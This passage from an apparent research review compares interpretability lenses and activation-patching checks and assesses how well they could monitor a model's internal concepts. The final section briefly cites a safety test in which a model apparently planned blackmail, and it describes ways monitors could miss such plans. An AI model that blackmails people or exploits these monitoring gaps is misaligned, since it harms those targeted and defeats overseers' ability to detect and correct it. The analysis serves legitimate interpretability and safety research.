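When the model proposes candidates, it could guess "black hole" from a description of gravity that traps light, just as a reader could. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the whole concept 89.9% of the time. Without any token from the lens, they still included the concept among their candidates for 43–71% of questions. Qwen3.6-27B's proposals were better without the lens than with it.

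A proposal is therefore not evidence that the model represented the concept when it processed the original prompt, so the evidence has to come from the score. Gong and colleagues tested the score by keeping the candidates fixed and replacing the original activation with the one from the other sentence in the pair. The rate at which the right concept ranked in the top ten fell from 61–87% to 1–10%, so the ranking depends on the activation as well as on the list of candidates.

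The activations could still differ because the sentences use different words. An activation that contains "gravity" and "light" might be closer to "black hole" than to an unrelated concept even if the model hadn't identified a black hole. A test on 37 pairs of concepts that begin with the same token provides some evidence against this. Concept Lens matched both sentences to the right concept in 19–26 of these pairs, depending on the model. Shuffling the representations among the concepts reduced this to 4–6 in the three smaller models. But these sentences also describe their concepts in different words, so the test mainly rules out that the method relies on the first token.

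The researchers also compared Concept Lens with R-lens against the probability the model assigned to each candidate as ordinary text. In Llama-3.1-8B, Concept Lens put the right concept in the top ten 98.3% of the time, compared with 70.6% for the text probability. In Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were much closer, at 90.0% and 88.1%, even though Concept Lens could use its best layer and the text method had only one attempt. For large models, the lens may add little to what one could learn by asking the model about the prompt.

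### Does the model need the expected concept?

Researchers decide which concept a question requires, but the model may reach the answer another way. It could link "boundary", "gravity" and "light" directly to "event horizon" without representing a black hole. A reading that doesn't find "black hole" could then be correct, so a low success rate wouldn't necessarily mean that the lens is poor. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that they have no certain answers to check their readings against. Unlike Biran and colleagues, they don't report removing questions that the model could answer from part of the prompt.

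The results also varied with the wording of the prompts. The researchers rewrote 1,518 of the prompts in three ways, each ending with a request for only the answer. With J-lens, the top-ten rate in Qwen3-14B fell from 31.5% on the original benchmark to at most 4.2%, while in Gemma-3-12B it rose from 37.4% to 43–56%. The two sets of prompts don't match exactly, but the differences suggest that a model's route to an answer, or the lens's ability to detect it, can change with the phrasing of the question.

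A successful swap is better evidence than a reading, but it may not show that the model applied the question to the new concept. Adding "black hole" could make the closely associated phrase "event horizon" more likely whatever the question. Anthropic's swap of France for China is more convincing because one replacement produced the right capital, language and continent. Swapping multi-token concepts and asking several questions about each would address this doubt.

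### A swap can open a new route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) shows that even a precise change to the answer can be misleading. The paper studies patches that copy only the part of an activation along a chosen direction. Such a direction can combine a disconnected part, which differs between prompts but has no effect on the output, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but normally stays the same.

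As an invented example, let an activation have two entries, and let the output depend only on the second:

| | First entry (disconnected) | Second entry (dormant) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt B | −1 | 0 |
| B after copying A's whole activation | 1 | 0 |
| B after copying A's value along the diagonal (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Copying the whole activation does not change the output, because the second entry is 0 in both prompts. Copying only the value along the diagonal moves B by (1, 1), which changes the second entry and therefore the output. This patch creates a signal that neither prompt contained, even though it seems to reveal information that the model uses.

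The same thing can happen in a real model. Makelov and colleagues examined how a model chooses between two people's names to complete a sentence. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching one direction in an MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the whole MLP didn't reduce it (−8%).

J-lens directions could include dormant parts that the model rarely uses, because they come from measurements of what affects the output. This is a serious concern for concept swaps. The problem is less likely, but still possible, with Template and Concept Lens directions, because they don't come from a search for the largest swap effect.

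Anthropic's experiments provide some reassurance. Swaps worked best when the original concept was already strongly present, and they took effect at the depth expected for an intermediate step. Their effects were also selective. For a passage in Spanish, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the famous author the model named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

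*Whose Effect Is It?* also notes a reply by Wu and colleagues that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. Someone who wants to steer a model may only need to show that a direction can control an answer. To learn how the model normally answers, researchers should also copy the whole activation from a prompt about the replacement concept. If copying it has little effect at the same place, the success of the narrower swap is suspect. Merin's experiment on cities, described in the section on probing, passed this kind of check for countries, but Gong and colleagues don't report one for their longer concepts.

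### Descriptions in full sentences

Natural language autoencoders avoid the limit on tokens by describing an activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the version that Anthropic developed in 2026. One model, the verbalizer, describes the activation, and another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that description. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) explains that training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction similar to the original activation, but does not require the description to be true.

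The two models could agree on wording that identifies the activation without describing it accurately. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an earlier system whose descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the verbalizer is also first trained on summaries that Claude wrote of the text before each activation. A description that mentions a black hole may therefore be just a plausible summary of the prompt.

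*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) also provides more favourable evidence. The researchers added and subtracted activations, as in the word arithmetic from the section on attention heads. The verbalizer's descriptions of the results mostly named the target of the analogy and rarely the subtracted word. No text produced these combined activations, so the verbalizer couldn't have succeeded by summarising a prompt.

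The oracle lens also pairs a describing model with a reconstructor, but its reconstructor stays fixed while the oracle learns. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that this makes invented details less likely, because the reconstructor can't adapt to them. But the oracle lens recovers much less of the activation.

### What single tokens miss in monitoring

The J-lens is attractive for monitoring because it needs only one extra matrix multiplication per layer before the unembedding, and people can read the output directly. But a monitor that searches the J-lens's lists for "blackmail" would have missed the word in Anthropic's safety test. Searching for "black" instead would flag texts about black holes and black coffee. Someone reading the whole list might recognise the fragments, but an automatic filter would need a way to identify which ones belong together.

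Even a list of complete words leaves out how the words are related. "Blackmail", "executive" and "affair" would appear whether the model was planning blackmail or summarising a news report about it. The oracle lens's phrases can include this information, as "blackmail him by revealing" does.

Concept Lens can detect judgements that have no one-token name. In one of Gong and colleagues' examples, Llama-3.1-8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to two versions of a puzzle, one of which contradicted itself. For the contradictory version, Concept Lens ranked "contradiction between the statements" first, although the model's answer gave no sign of the problem. In another example, "humour or irony" ranked 3rd for a sarcastic remark and 4,930th for the same words said sincerely. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often a monitor would detect such differences.

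The J-lens would still have limits even with better names for concepts. Its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of Claude's layers, and the Spanish passage shows that a model can do some tasks without relying on the concepts in the list. A harmful habit that training had made automatic might therefore not appear in the list.

Concept Lens carries a further risk because its candidates come from the model's own completions of the prompt. If a model had a plan unrelated to the text, its completions might never include the right words. Concept Lens also takes about four seconds per prompt to read 52 layers of Qwen3.6-27B, which is practical for examining suspicious conversations but slow for checking every token a model writes.
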